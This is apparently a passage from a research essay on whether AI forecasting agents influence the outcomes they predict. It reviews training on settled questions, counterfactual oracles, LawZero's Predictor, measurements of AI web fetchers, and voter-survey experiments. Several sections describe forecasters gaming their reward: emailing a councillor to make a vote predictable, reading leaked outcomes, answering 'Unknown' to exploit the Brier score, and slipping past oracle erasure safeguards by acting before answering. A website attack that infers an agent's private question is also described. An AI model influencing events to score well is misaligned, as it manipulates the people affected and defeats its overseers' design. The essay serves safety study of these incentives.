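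The model had ten turns per question and could make up to three web searches. It could also read pages, consult old versions of Wikipedia articles and fetch financial data up to the cutoff. Many live web pages reveal how old questions turned out, so the researchers blocked prediction-market sites, dropped results dated after the cutoff, and had another language model check the rest for leaks. The reward was one minus the Brier score, or 0.55 if the model submitted no forecast. A forecast of 0.5 would have received 0.75.

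On 265 later questions, also settled, the trained model submitted a forecast almost every time, up from 79% before training. Its average calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Its search attempts fell from 3.8 per run to 2.25. (The limit was three searches, so the earlier figure presumably includes attempts that the system refused.)

The trained model's forecasts were not very good. Its average Brier score was 0.254, with 0.25 filled in for any missing forecast. Answering 0.5 to every question would have scored 0.25, and the market's prices scored 0.189. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the four commercial models in the comparison, did slightly worse than the trained model, at 0.256. Better research can't explain all of the improvement in calibration, because when Afifi and colleagues trained a version with searching switched off, its calibration error fell by a similar proportion, from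 0.170 to 0.103.

They attribute the drop in searches to the model repeating fewer queries after empty or filtered results. The low reward for not finishing may also have contributed, since a model that keeps searching can run out of turns. This reward can't have made the model concerned about side effects, because it was the same whether or not a search disturbed the world.

The experiment shows that developers can train a model's research behaviour without rewarding influence. It provides little evidence of how the model would behave on a live question if it could message people, because Afifi and colleagues gave the model neither live questions nor a messaging tool.

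### What training on settled questions leaves open

Suppose one forecaster tries to find out what will happen, and another tries to get the best score by any available means. They behave identically on settled questions, where influencing events can't improve a score. Training on these questions doesn't reward attempts to influence events, but it doesn't penalise them either, so it favours neither forecaster. If both were then given an email tool and a live question about a council vote, only the second would write to a councillor to make the vote more predictable.

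Earlier training may then determine which kind of forecaster the developer gets. Afifi and colleagues started with a general-purpose model that could already call tools and trained it using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If such a model had previously learned to complete office tasks by chasing people by email, forecasting practice without an email tool would give it no occasion to unlearn the habit. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say that instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or the program around a predictive language model can easily give it goals, but they don't test whether those goals survive later training as a forecaster.

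Training on settled questions can also create bad habits. If the leak filters are imperfect, the model earns high rewards by searching for pages that reveal the outcome. On a live question, the closest equivalent is repeatedly reloading the council's page. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the ultimate goal of such training as search and reasoning skills that transfer to later use, but the habit of searching for the outcome could transfer too.

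Rewarding accurate forecasts can also lead a model to favour answers whose correctness is easy to predict. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained a model to answer open-ended questions and state its confidence in each answer. When the reward was the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. That answer is nearly always wrong, so a confidence near zero is nearly always accurate. The model had no power over the events, but it could choose an answer whose probability was easy to estimate. Adding a reward for correct answers produced better results.

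One possible remedy is to grade the research as well as the forecast. A grader using a rubric (a written list of criteria) could mark the forecaster down for emailing a decision-maker, even on a settled question, where the outcome score would not reflect the email. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes that rewards based only on outcomes may reinforce shortcuts, but that earlier work on rubrics leaves open how to assign credit across a long series of research steps.

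### The prediction-seeking agent

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what happens when an agent chooses all its actions to make its predictions accurate. The idealised agent has unlimited computing power and earns a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It acts to earn as many future points as it can. It also has access to a "delusion box", a device that can rewrite its observations before they reach it.

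Ring and Orseau argue that once the agent is confident the box exists, it will program the box to produce a predictable sequence and stop observing the world. The agent loses points when the world surprises it, and a constant signal would never surprise it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that their arguments are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau themselves call their results "statements" rather than theorems.

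A delusion box would not help the bridge forecaster, because someone else compares its forecast with the council's minutes. To get the same benefit, it would have to change the vote or the minutes. The forecaster is also normally rewarded for one question at a time, whereas Ring and Orseau's agent plans for a long run of predictions. They still share an incentive, because an agent rewarded for correct predictions gains by making the world simpler as well as by understanding it.

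Ring and Orseau contrast this agent with a knowledge-seeking one, which earns its reward by ruling out hypotheses and so looks for observations it can't predict. They argue that it would not consistently use the box. However, rewarding a forecaster only for information gain would create a different incentive to interfere. The result of a toss-up vote provides more information than the result of a vote that will probably pass, so the forecaster could gain by making a likely result uncertain and then learning the outcome.

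### Counterfactual oracles

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to stop an oracle from steering events through its answers. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, which the paper calls an erasure. After an erasure, an automatic program waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward, whatever happens next. The oracle therefore does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

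In one experiment, a small neural network forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been without the forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were erased before anyone read them. It kept making errors when they were published, as it should, because it was predicting what profits would be without a published forecast.

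Other researchers have refined the design. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents it as two linked worlds, the actual one and one in which nobody reads the answer. Only the second affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world through its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) moves the erasures into the model the oracle uses for planning, so they never have to happen in reality.

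These designs remove only the incentive to influence events through the forecast itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the AI "can only affect the world through its answers", and they leave AIs that can act in other ways to future research. Suppose their oracle can email the councillor before it answers, and the system erases one answer in a hundred. The email goes out whether or not the answer is erased. In an erased run, the oracle expects a reward of 0.84 if it has sent the email and 0.75 if it has done nothing. Because it is rewarded only in erased runs, its expected rewards across all runs are 0.0084 and 0.0075, so it still does better by sending the email.

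The system could withhold the email as well in the runs it scores, but then no reply would arrive, and the oracle could not learn how to use one. The same problem applies to any research that needs a live response from a person. Searches are easier to handle because the system can return stored pages without contacting anyone.

Running several copies makes the problem worse. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the second oracle's answer might change the world the first is forecasting. Murphy's agent makes five runs per question by default. If such an agent could send email, holding back the message from one run would not stop the messages from the other four.

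Their other design restricts the oracle to a list of answers that people consider safe. Probabilities would be easy to add to such a list. But for a forecaster that uses tools, the list would also have to cover every query and message it sends before answering.

### LawZero's Predictor and scaffold

The disinterested predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose is a project of LawZero, an AI safety organisation. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with a footballer who wants to predict Brazil's World Cup result accurately. If he plays for Brazil, he can predict a loss and then throw the game. Bengio and colleagues try to train the predictor so that it doesn't develop a motive to make its predictions come true, rather than monitor a system that already has one.

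Bengio and colleagues' central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Developers train it on a fixed dataset to approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability implied by a starting belief and the data. Bengio and colleagues require this training to be consequence-invariant. No part of it, including the objective, the update rule and the choice among saved versions, may reward or penalise a Predictor for the actual or expected effects of deploying its answers.

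Developers may record what happened after an earlier version's forecasts and add this to the training data for a later version. But they must not treat convenient results from the current version's forecasts as a reason to select it.

Formally, the paper calls training consequence-invariant if, for any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the starting probabilities, it treats a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. In one example, a point moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. If left and right are mirror images, a consequence-invariant predictor can't steer the point towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to treat +5 differently from −5. It could still steer the point towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also that their requirement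 is hard to check from a model's behaviour.

An obvious objection is that a useful AI has to run experiments, ask questions and look things up. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues answer that these jobs can go to the scaffold, which must follow explicit, audited criteria. They allow tool use only under three conditions:

- The tool call reduces the Predictor's approximation error on the current query.
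- The result enters the Predictor only as information on which to base its answer.
- The call doesn't train the Predictor to steer the world through its calls.

New documents must also pass through a step that records who made each claim, so that the Predictor doesn't treat the claim as established fact. If a learned component chooses the tool calls, developers should define its success as improving the Predictor's training objective, not as achieving downstream effects. According to the appendix, however, training the Predictor on its own interactions, with feedback about their downstream effects, "reintroduces the consequence-dependent selection pressure" that the design is meant to exclude.

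Live training with delayed rewards can push a model to influence the events it forecasts. Afifi and colleagues also train a model on its own interactions, but they use questions that are already settled, so the reward doesn't reflect any effect those interactions had on the event. Their method therefore avoids the pressure that worries Bengio and colleagues, though it falls outside the setting Bengio and colleagues analyse.

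The three conditions do not rule out accidental influence. Suppose a scaffold emails the undecided councillor on behalf of a Predictor whose training is already complete. Her reply makes the forecast more accurate, the Predictor uses it only as information, and the exchange is not used for training. The email meets all three conditions, but it may still have changed her vote.

The rule for learned tool-choosers is also hard to apply in practice, because the training objective measures distance from the posterior, which is generally too hard to compute exactly. A developer would be tempted to score the tool-chooser against actual outcomes instead. This is harmless on questions that are already settled, but on open questions it would again reward the tool-chooser for influencing events.

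Bengio and colleagues exclude the design of a tool-using agent and the safety of agentic scaffolds from their paper's scope. They also exclude misuse, hostile inputs, harm from honest mistakes, and interactions between several Predictors. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, but their argument that this bound is small concerns harms that require many coordinated errors. It doesn't cover harm from a single persuasive email, which requires no errors. The argument also starts from a randomly initialised network, in which dangerous patterns should be rare. A developer who starts from an existing language model, as Afifi and colleagues did, can't assume that they are rare.

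### Whether good prediction requires choosing one's own data

The Predictor has no drive to investigate. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine two theories that fit all past observations equally well. A scientist would look for an experiment to tell them apart, but the Predictor averages their predictions. Asked about a bridge vote on which the evidence is evenly balanced, it would output 0.5 without looking for more evidence.

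In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that a "tool AI", which only computes answers, is at a serious disadvantage to an "agent AI", which acts. Some data are far more useful than others, so a system that picks its own data will learn faster. In one toy problem that Gwern cites, letting the learner choose its examples reduces the number it needs to reach an error rate ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε). For an error rate of one in a thousand, that means about ten examples instead of about a thousand. Gwern also argues that an agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

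Forecasting research offers some support for this. Afifi and colleagues cite earlier work in which training improved a forecaster's score by 7 points when it had research material to read and by 3 points when it didn't. But a system can choose its data without having much power over events. Most of Gwern's examples are decisions such as which images to train on or how long to compute, and a forecaster can likewise choose its searches without being able to email anyone.

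The claim that agents never do worse than tools implies that a forecaster that can email councillors should score at least as well as one that can't, but some of its advantage may come from changing votes. Gwern includes this possibility among the dangers of oracles, noting that a system can make questions easier to answer by simplifying or controlling the world.

Even a scaffold that is separate from the Predictor needs a rule for choosing research, and that rule can create an incentive to influence events. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, argues that a tool asked for the best plan will tend to propose plans that use the tool itself as an agent. Something similar can happen here with a completely honest Predictor. If the scaffold queries it for the expected Brier loss after each action in the earlier bridge example, the Predictor correctly returns 0.21 for the search and 0.13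 for the email with a reply. A scaffold that picks the lowest number sends the email. Its rule creates the incentive to influence the vote, although neither component has a hidden goal.

The scaffold could instead reject any action that shifts the probability of closure by more than, say, one percentage point, then choose the most informative of those that remain. Before sending the email, it would query the Predictor for the probability with the email and without it. The answers would be 0.8 and 0.5, so it would reject the email. Bengio and colleagues' design suits this check because they want the Predictor to answer questions about the effects of interventions. The check would miss an email that changes individual votes without changing the average. It also depends on the Predictor correctly predicting how councillors respond to emails from strangers. If the Predictor wrongly predicted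 that they ignore such emails, the check would let every one through.

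## Web searches and page visits: measurements of what they leave behind

Searching the web and opening pages are the most common research actions, and the only ones available to many forecasters. Other people's servers record these requests, even when the forecaster has no incentive to influence events. Researchers have measured these records in some detail, but they know much less about what happens when someone reads a log or a visitor count and acts on it.

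### One query, from model to website

Suppose the model in the bridge example writes the query "bridge closure council vote". The scaffold sends it to a search provider, which may be the company that runs the model or a separate firm. For example, *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that send queries to search services such as Tavily. The provider can record the query, the time and the customer's account.

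The provider returns a list of pages, and the model picks the council's agenda. A program called a fetcher then requests that page from the council's server. A commercial AI service uses its own fetcher, so the server's log records the service's network address instead of the forecaster's. The log may also contain the time, the page requested and the User-Agent, a line of text in which the visiting program identifies itself. It does not contain the forecasting question or the probability.

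If the forecaster runs on someone's own computer, their internet provider can also watch the traffic. Encryption hides the contents of the pages but often leaves the website names visible. The provider could record that the computer contacted the council's site at 10:04 and a newspaper's at 10:05.

Sometimes the council's log records nothing at all, because the AI service already has a copy of the page and answers from that.

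### Requests that ask for no change

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022) sets out the standard that web browsers and servers follow. It classes some request types as "safe", including GET, which browsers and fetchers use to retrieve a page. A safe request is "essentially read-only", meaning that the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. Reasonable use of safe requests should also cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden. POST, which browsers use to submit many forms, is not classed as safe.

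A safe request can still have side effects. Most servers log every request, and Fielding notes that a full log could make the server fail. Clicking an advertisement also sends a safe request, but the advertiser often pays for the click. If a group that opposes the bridge closure has bought search advertisements, a forecaster that clicks one spends a little of the group's campaign money.

Fielding's most serious example is software that lets people edit a website through ordinary page addresses, such as "page?do=delete". A program meant only to read such a site can delete pages by following every link. The standard requires the site's owner to block such actions when a safe request would trigger them.

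Under the HTTP standard, a client is not accountable for effects it did not request, but those effects can still matter to a forecast. A scaffold that allowed only GET requests would stop a forecaster from submitting most forms, but the forecaster's visits would still add to the council's visitor count. Forty identical GET requests have the same intended effect as one, but the server may log all forty.

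### What two test websites recorded

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, measured what commercial AI services do when someone asks them about a web page. They built two websites with the same content. Visitors reached one through Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, and the other directly. Each test page contained a code that nobody could guess, so a service that gave the code must have read the page. The page's address included a tag for the service being tested, so the researchers could match each request in their logs to the service that sent it, even if the request was labelled as coming from something else.

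Between September and November 2026, they queried the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI APIs, usually at least three times per condition. They also tested ten consumer apps and, less thoroughly, Google's API.

| Service | Median requests per question | Network addresses seen | Reads robots.txt | Reuses a stored page for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 235 | No | About 30 minutes |
| Anthropic | 1 | 47 | Yes | A day or more |
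| xAI | 6 | 7,774 | No sign of it | A day or more |

Each question named a single page, so a median of one means one request for that page. A whole research task produces far more traffic. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which one question to an AI search service could trigger 10 to 40 fetches. The agents that Jeong and colleagues studied visited 70 to 140 different domains per task.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers identify themselves as ChatGPT-User and Claude-User. xAI's fetcher gives the User-Agent of an ordinary Safari or Chrome browser on a Mac, and its requests came from about 1,260 networks. The researchers checked 100 of these requests by hand and traced 62 to internet and phone companies and 38 to hosting firms. A website owner would have trouble telling xAI's visits from human ones.

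The file robots.txt lists the pages that a site's owner allows automated visitors to read. Anthropic's fetcher reads the rules and caches them for about an hour. OpenAI says the rules may not apply to its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, because a person starts each visit. That argument is weaker for a forecaster that runs on a schedule.

The services also respond differently to server errors. When a site returned an error, OpenAI's fetcher sent at least three requests for a single question, xAI's sent five to seven, and Anthropic's stopped after one. A server can specify how long to wait before retrying, and Chen and colleagues set a delay of ten seconds, but no service waited and then retried. If 300 forecasters using xAI's fetcher all asked for the council's agenda in the minute when its server started to fail, the server would receive 2,100 requests at seven each, or 35 a second. Many servers could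 handle that, but a small one that was already failing might not. Nobody in these studies has observed such an outage, because the researchers tested only their own sites and did not try to overload them.

At a much larger scale, bot traffic does burden websites. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, explained in slides presented in July 2025 that people mostly read popular pages, which nearby servers keep ready in a cache. Bots also request obscure pages, which more often have to come from the main data centres. According to Wikimedia figures quoted by Chen and colleagues, AI bots account for roughly 35% of page views but over 65% of the most resource-intensive requests. Most of this traffic is unrelated to forecasting.

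### One visit, many answers

All three services answered one customer's question from a page they had fetched for another customer. To test this, Chen and colleagues asked about one code on a page and then, from a second account, about a different code on the same page. The services gave the second code correctly without sending the website another request, so they must have kept the page and not just the earlier answer. The ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral apps also shared pages between users, while the DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI apps fetched the page again every time.

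This changes the earlier example of a forecaster that reloads the council's agenda forty times in a week, or about once every four hours. With OpenAI's fetcher, the stored copy would expire between reloads, so all forty would reach the council's server. With Anthropic's, only about seven would reach it if each copy lasted a day. xAI's fetcher would also fetch the page about seven times, but it sends six requests each time, so the server would receive about 42.

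Even with the reloads, a forecaster could miss a last-minute change to the agenda, because the information it gets may be hours old. Chen and colleagues asked the services to read public counters that only go up, such as the number of the latest post on a news site. OpenAI's answers were typically about an hour out of date, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven, while Google's were almost always current.

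This behavior can change quickly. Until 15 October, Anthropic's fetcher ignored instructions not to store a page. From 17 October, it followed those instructions on the test sites and fetched those pages again for every question. The test sites were new and little known, and the services may treat well-known sites differently.

### Which counters the traffic moves

A count from the server's log includes every request that reaches the server, unless someone filters the log. Many websites instead count visitors with a script in the page that runs in the visitor's browser and reports the visit to an analytics company.

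Chen and colleagues tested whether fetchers run scripts, though they did not test visitor counters. They made pages on which most of the codes appeared only after a script had decoded them. A normal browser displayed all the codes. The three services returned only the code in the page's plain text, and none of their fetchers requested a script stored in a separate file. This suggests that a counter that depends on a script would miss these visits. It would probably count visits by a forecaster that controls a full browser, as some web agents do.

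Downloads work more like server logs. OpenAI's fetcher downloaded test files in Markdown, XML, CSV and Word formats, but the service rejected all four as unsupported. If a question depends on a server's count of downloads of a CSV file, a forecaster using this fetcher would add one to the count without learning anything from the file. xAI's fetcher downloaded large pages in full, at 2 megabytes each, several times per question, although the service used only the first half megabyte.

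### How the words of a query reach outsiders

Google Search Console shows website owners which Google searches their pages appeared in. According to TechSpot, some owners began finding what looked like entire ChatGPT prompts among the search terms in September 2025, often about personal or work problems. Some were longer than 300 characters, according to *Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet*, a report from that November.

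heise's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console* describes how two consultants, Jason Packer and Slobodan Manić, investigated. Packer counted about 200 such entries for one website, all of which began with a ChatGPT web address. The pair found a faulty input box that apparently made ChatGPT search the web for every prompt, with that address added at the front. Google then showed the text to the owners of sites that it judged relevant to the address. OpenAI said that it had fixed an error affecting a small number of searches, but did not confirm the consultants' explanation, and Packer himself stopped short of certainty.

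A forecaster's prompt can contain the full question, its deadline and the current market price. A similar fault could reveal all of this to the owners of the websites in the search results, including the council.

Search terms can become visible to a website's owner even when nothing has malfunctioned. *Yes, Go On* (Suganthan, 2026) analyses sixteen months of Search Console data for the author's website. One recorded search was a program's complete instructions for finding the current weather in Dubai, including an order not to invent results. The author's page appeared in the results for this search about 2,160 times in five days in July, or about 430 times a day. The site averaged roughly 13,400 appearances a day over a 59-day period that summer, so the appearances from this one prompt were equal to around 3% of its usual daily total.

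Google hides the text of rare searches from site owners, and it reported no search terms for 57.7% of the site's appearances in search results in that period. Site owners therefore won't see most queries from a forecaster that words each one differently, but they are more likely to see a query that a benchmark sends hundreds of times.

A forecaster can also reveal its search terms directly to a website by using the site's search box. Fielding warns that some forms put what the visitor types into the page address. If the council's search box works like this, a search for "bridge closure vote" will leave those words in its server's log.

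### Guessing the question from the browsing

An observer may be able to work out what an agent is researching even without seeing its search terms. Jeong and colleagues studied an observer, such as an internet provider or an office network, that can see the names of the websites an agent contacts and when it visits them. They trained a language model on the browsing records of agents working on known prompts, so that it could reconstruct a prompt from a record. The model recovered over 73% of the content of users' prompts, by the researchers' own measure of similarity. From several sessions, it could also infer up to 19 of 32 personal traits. The attack still worked when 40% of the record was hidden from the observer.

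The method assumes that the agent runs on the user's own machine and the user does not hide website names with a virtual private network or similar tool. The observer also has little power over most events. A provider's staff would learn that a customer was interested in the bridge, but they could not vote on it. The risk is greater for a question about a company merger, for example, because someone who guessed the question could trade on it or tip off a rival.

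*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng et al., 2026) shows that a website can do something similar. An attacker places a link on a page that the agent is likely to read. The link leads to the attacker's own site, which offers references on different topics, and the agent's choice reveals what it wants to know. In one example, an agent researching why influenza can be deadlier than Covid-19 for children first chooses "Biological Mechanisms" over "Clinical Outcomes", and then "Immune Response" over "Pathogenesis". After these two choices, the attacker knows roughly what the agent is looking for, although the agent has never sent its question.

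Tests of the attack used four agents, 500 questions from the StackExchange websites, and 378 turns of conversation from 26 invented users. The score was F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when the attacker misses real concepts or adds false ones. The attack averaged 0.89 for the concepts in a question and 0.80 for the users' profiles, and took about six choices per question. Four existing defences lowered the scores by less than 0.03. A new defence, in which the agent retrieves pages without regard to the private question and makes its selection locally, reduced both scores to 0.39.

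Even without such traps, the owner of an ordinary council website can see in the log which pages a visitor opened. A visitor who opens the agenda, the engineer's report and the list of councillors in quick succession is probably interested in the vote. Neither study examined whether anyone who guessed an agent's question then behaved differently.

### Questions settled by counts

For most events, a visit to a web page matters only if a person notices it and reacts. But if the question is about a count, the visit itself may be counted. This could affect the outcomes of questions about page views, downloads or how often people search for a name, as well as the podcast rankings mentioned earlier.

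The Dubai prompt is evidence that Google included automated searches in at least one count, the one in Search Console. Google Trends, the company's public index of search interest, is a separate product, so the example does not show whether such searches also raise a name's score there.

Wikipedia publishes its page views and tries to separate people from programs. According to Wikimedia's documentation, it labels a view "spider" if the visitor's User-Agent identifies it as a bot, and "automated" if the visit otherwise looks automatic under a set of rules. Requests through Wikipedia's programming interface count as page views if they come from the mobile app, which suggests that a forecaster reading articles through that interface would not add to the count.

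AI fetchers don't fit neatly into these categories. On Phabricator, Wikimedia's public tracker for technical tasks, staff propose labelling visits that AI agents make to answer users' questions, and ask whether to classify them as a type of "spider". They plan to recognise the agents by User-Agent and leave out those that don't identify themselves. That method would find ChatGPT-User and Claude-User but miss xAI's fetcher, which looks like a browser.

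Wikimedia's other rules also miss some automated traffic. In one case on Wikimedia Phabricator, an analyst investigated sudden rises in apparently human traffic, all from desktop Chrome and a few countries. The system had correctly labelled some of the automated requests but missed most of them, probably because they came from many different addresses. Many articles' view counts rose sharply, although the analyst found no sign that anyone was trying to push a particular article up the rankings.

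Wikimedia can also revise its page-view counts after publishing them. Around May 2025, it noticed unusually heavy traffic that seemed human and came mostly from Brazil. It improved its bot detection and reclassified its data for March to August. Much of the extra traffic in May and June came from bots built to avoid detection, according to a Wikimedia post that NDTV quotes. A question about human page views in May could therefore have a different answer in October than in June, even if no forecaster had opened the article.

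Comparisons over longer periods have a similar problem. Wikimedia introduced its "automated" category on 29 April 2020, and before then it counted views of that kind as human. According to a note on Wikimedia Phabricator, staff would keep including them in their main reports for a time to keep the figures comparable with earlier years. A forecasting question about page views therefore needs to specify the category and the date on which someone will read the figure.

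Forecasters probably account for a tiny part of Wikipedia's traffic. Pew Research Center reports that Wikipedia articles have averaged about 508 million views a day over the past decade, and that bots and other programs produced more than 88 billion views in 2025, or over 240 million a day. A few hundred visits wouldn't be noticeable in these totals, but they could be if a question concerns a single article with few readers.

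### A page near 10,000 views

Suppose a question asks whether a page will get at least 10,000 views on a particular day, and the page would get 9,950 without any forecasters. A benchmark includes the question, and 300 runs each open the page once that day. The runs might come from 60 forecasters making five runs each, the default number for Murphy's agent. The answer to the question then depends on whether the runs share a stored copy of the page.

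| How the runs obtain the page | Extra views | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No runs | 0 | 9,950 | No |
| Each run fetches the page | 300 | 10,250 | Yes |
| Shared copy, kept for 30 minutes | 43 | 9,993 | No |
| Shared copy, kept all day | 1 | 9,951 | No |

The third case assumes that the runs are evenly spaced, one every 4.8 minutes. The first run fetches the page, the next six use the stored copy, and the eighth, 33.6 minutes after the first, has to fetch the page again. This pattern produces 43 fetches a day. A fetcher that sends six requests each time, as xAI's does, would add 258 views instead and change the answer. If the stored copy lasted all day, that fetcher would add only six views.

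Sharing a stored copy may help less when a benchmark starts many runs at once, as benchmarks often do. If all 300 runs request the page before the service has stored a copy, each might trigger its own fetch. Chen and colleagues did not test this, but they found that adding an extra item to the end of a page's address usually made the services treat it as a new page. Runs that use slightly different addresses may therefore not share a copy either.

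The counting rules matter just as much. If the page is a Wikipedia article and Wikimedia labels all 300 visits as automated, the total stays at 9,950 when the question counts only views in the "user" category, but includes the extra 300 when it counts all views. A counter that depends on a script would probably miss those visits either way.

Nobody knows in advance that a page will fall exactly 50 views short, so suppose instead that its daily views follow a bell curve with a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 500. Without the benchmark, the chance of reaching 10,000 is 50%. It rises to about 73% with 300 extra views, 53% with 43, and 50.1% with one. By the earlier formula, a forecaster that knows about the 300 extra views has an influence gain of about 0.05, which is more than the 0.04 that the bridge forecaster gained by finding the engineer's report.

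If a page averages a million views with a standard deviation of 50,000, the same 300 visits would raise its chance of passing a million from 50% to only 50.2%.

### When someone has to act on the numbers

The bridge vote does not depend on a count, so a visit to the agenda can affect it only by influencing people. The clerk who alerted the chair in the earlier example could mistake the forecaster's visits for residents' if the statistics come from the server's log and the clerk overlooks the name ChatGPT-User, or if the visits come from a fetcher that resembles a browser. If the council counts visitors with a script, the clerk would probably see no jump. Chen and colleagues traced the requests only to the log, so this effect on the vote is plausible but has not been measured.

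There is better evidence that website owners respond to searches. *Yes, Go On* advises them to look for follow-up questions such as "what about resend?", which names a rival product, and to add a section about that product to the page. It also recommends ignoring searches that obviously come from programs, but it sorts searches by their wording, so a forecaster that asks "what about repairing the bridge instead?" would look like a curious resident. If a local news site published an article in response, councillors might read it, and so might other forecasters, who could mistake it for independent evidence of public interest. Each step is believable, but a single query is very unlikely to lead to all of them.

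## Questions and messages to people: experiments on whether asking changes behaviour

Page visits affect a decision only if someone notices them, but an email or phone call reaches a person directly. Just asking someone about an action may change how likely they are to take it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect or the mere-measurement effect. A forecaster that polls voters or emails councillors could cause this effect without trying to persuade anyone.

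The first experiments on voting found a huge effect. Later ones, with far more people, found a small effect or none.

### The first voting experiments

*Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) built on a 1980 experiment by the psychologist Sherman. Sherman asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49% said they would. When later asked to do it, 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who had not.

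Greenwald and colleagues tried the same thing on voting. On the evening before the 1984 US presidential election, callers phoned 60 Ohio State University students who had registered to vote on campus. They checked that each student knew where and when to vote, and also asked 32 of them, picked by drawing slips of paper, whether they expected to vote. All 32 said yes, and the callers then asked for their main reason. According to county records, 26 of the 32 voted (81%), compared with 16 of the other 28 (57%).

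In such a small group, a difference of 24 percentage points is about eight students. The result barely passed the usual test of statistical significance, and it did not pass with a common correction for small samples. A month earlier, the team had asked unregistered students whether they expected to register. Registration was about ten percentage points higher among those asked, but the difference was not statistically significant in a sample of 62.

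The next two experiments, in Seattle, were larger. Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues (1988), in *The Self-Prophecy Effect*, report that asking made no difference in the general election of November 1986, but 87% of the comparison group voted anyway, which left little room for turnout to rise. In a quieter primary in September 1987, about 41% of the people asked for a prediction voted, compared with 34% of the others. Nearly all of this difference came from people who had voted in exactly three of the previous five elections, whose turnout was 59% with the question and 33% without it.

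The researchers had not expected this pattern, and it came from a sample of 126 people, so it needed a new test. It is plausible that a question has the most effect on people who could go either way, such as an undecided councillor.

### Larger replications

Gerber, Orlich and Smith (2003), in *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, repeated the Ohio experiment with people more typical of American voters. According to a summary by the research centre J-PAL, *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, interviewers phoned 1,160 registered voters in a New England town just before the presidential primary of March 2000. They drew cards to decide whether to ask each person for a prediction, a reason for voting, both, or neither. Turnout did not differ significantly between the groups. In their review of experiments on voter turnout, Gerber and Green (2017) put the effect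 of adding the prediction question at −0.1 percentage points.

The largest test took place during Pennsylvania's 2008 Democratic primary. In *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, Nickerson and Rogers (2010) randomly assigned 19,411 of 287,228 registered Democrats to each of three phone scripts. The rest received no call. The first script reminded people of the election and their duty to vote. The second added a question about whether they intended to vote, and the third added questions about when they would go, where they would set out from, and what they would be doing beforehand.

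Callers reached only about a quarter of the people on their lists, so the researchers scaled up the differences in turnout to estimate the effect on those who took the call. The reminder had no measurable effect. Asking about intentions raised turnout by 2.0 points, with a standard error of 1.5, so the true effect could plausibly be from about −1 to 5 points. The script with the planning questions raised turnout by 4.1 points, and by 9.1 points among people in households with only one eligible voter. Nickerson and Rogers suggest that people who live with other voters have often made a plan already. Two other phone experiments that Gerber and Green cite found negligible effects from planning questions, so the larger effect of the planning script may not replicate.

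If planning questions do have a larger effect, that is a problem for forecasters, who have good reason to ask them. Saying yes when asked about voting is poor evidence that a person will vote. Over 85% of the people who answered in Pennsylvania said they would, but turnout in the group that received no call was 43%. A careful interviewer would also ask whether the person had thought about when and how to vote, and those questions may themselves make voting more likely.

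Gerber and Green also describe a study closer to what a polling forecaster would do, in which pollsters for major news organisations asked registered voters about their voting intentions and political views. The people assigned to the survey voted at the same rate as a randomly chosen group that received no call. Emails sent to almost a quarter of a million people in thirteen experiments also had a negligible effect on turnout, although those emails urged people to vote rather than only asking about it.

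### Buying cars, attending clinics and publication bias

Marketing researchers found the effect on purchases. *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior* (Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein, 1993) tested whether asking people if they intend to buy something changes what they buy. Gerber and Green cite it as evidence that asking people about their plans to buy a car affects later purchases. *The Effect of Measuring Intent on Brand-Level Purchase Behavior* (Fitzsimons and Morwitz, 1996) found that car owners were more likely to buy their current brand again if someone had asked them about their intentions.

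The second result suggests that a question can strengthen a preference that people already have. If a poll did this to councillors, it would make their votes on the bridge more predictable, which would improve the forecaster's score. It would not systematically favour either side.

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, estimate the average effect. Most measure it in standard deviations. For an action that half of people would take anyway, the standard deviation is 0.5, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations changes the share of people who take it by about five percentage points.

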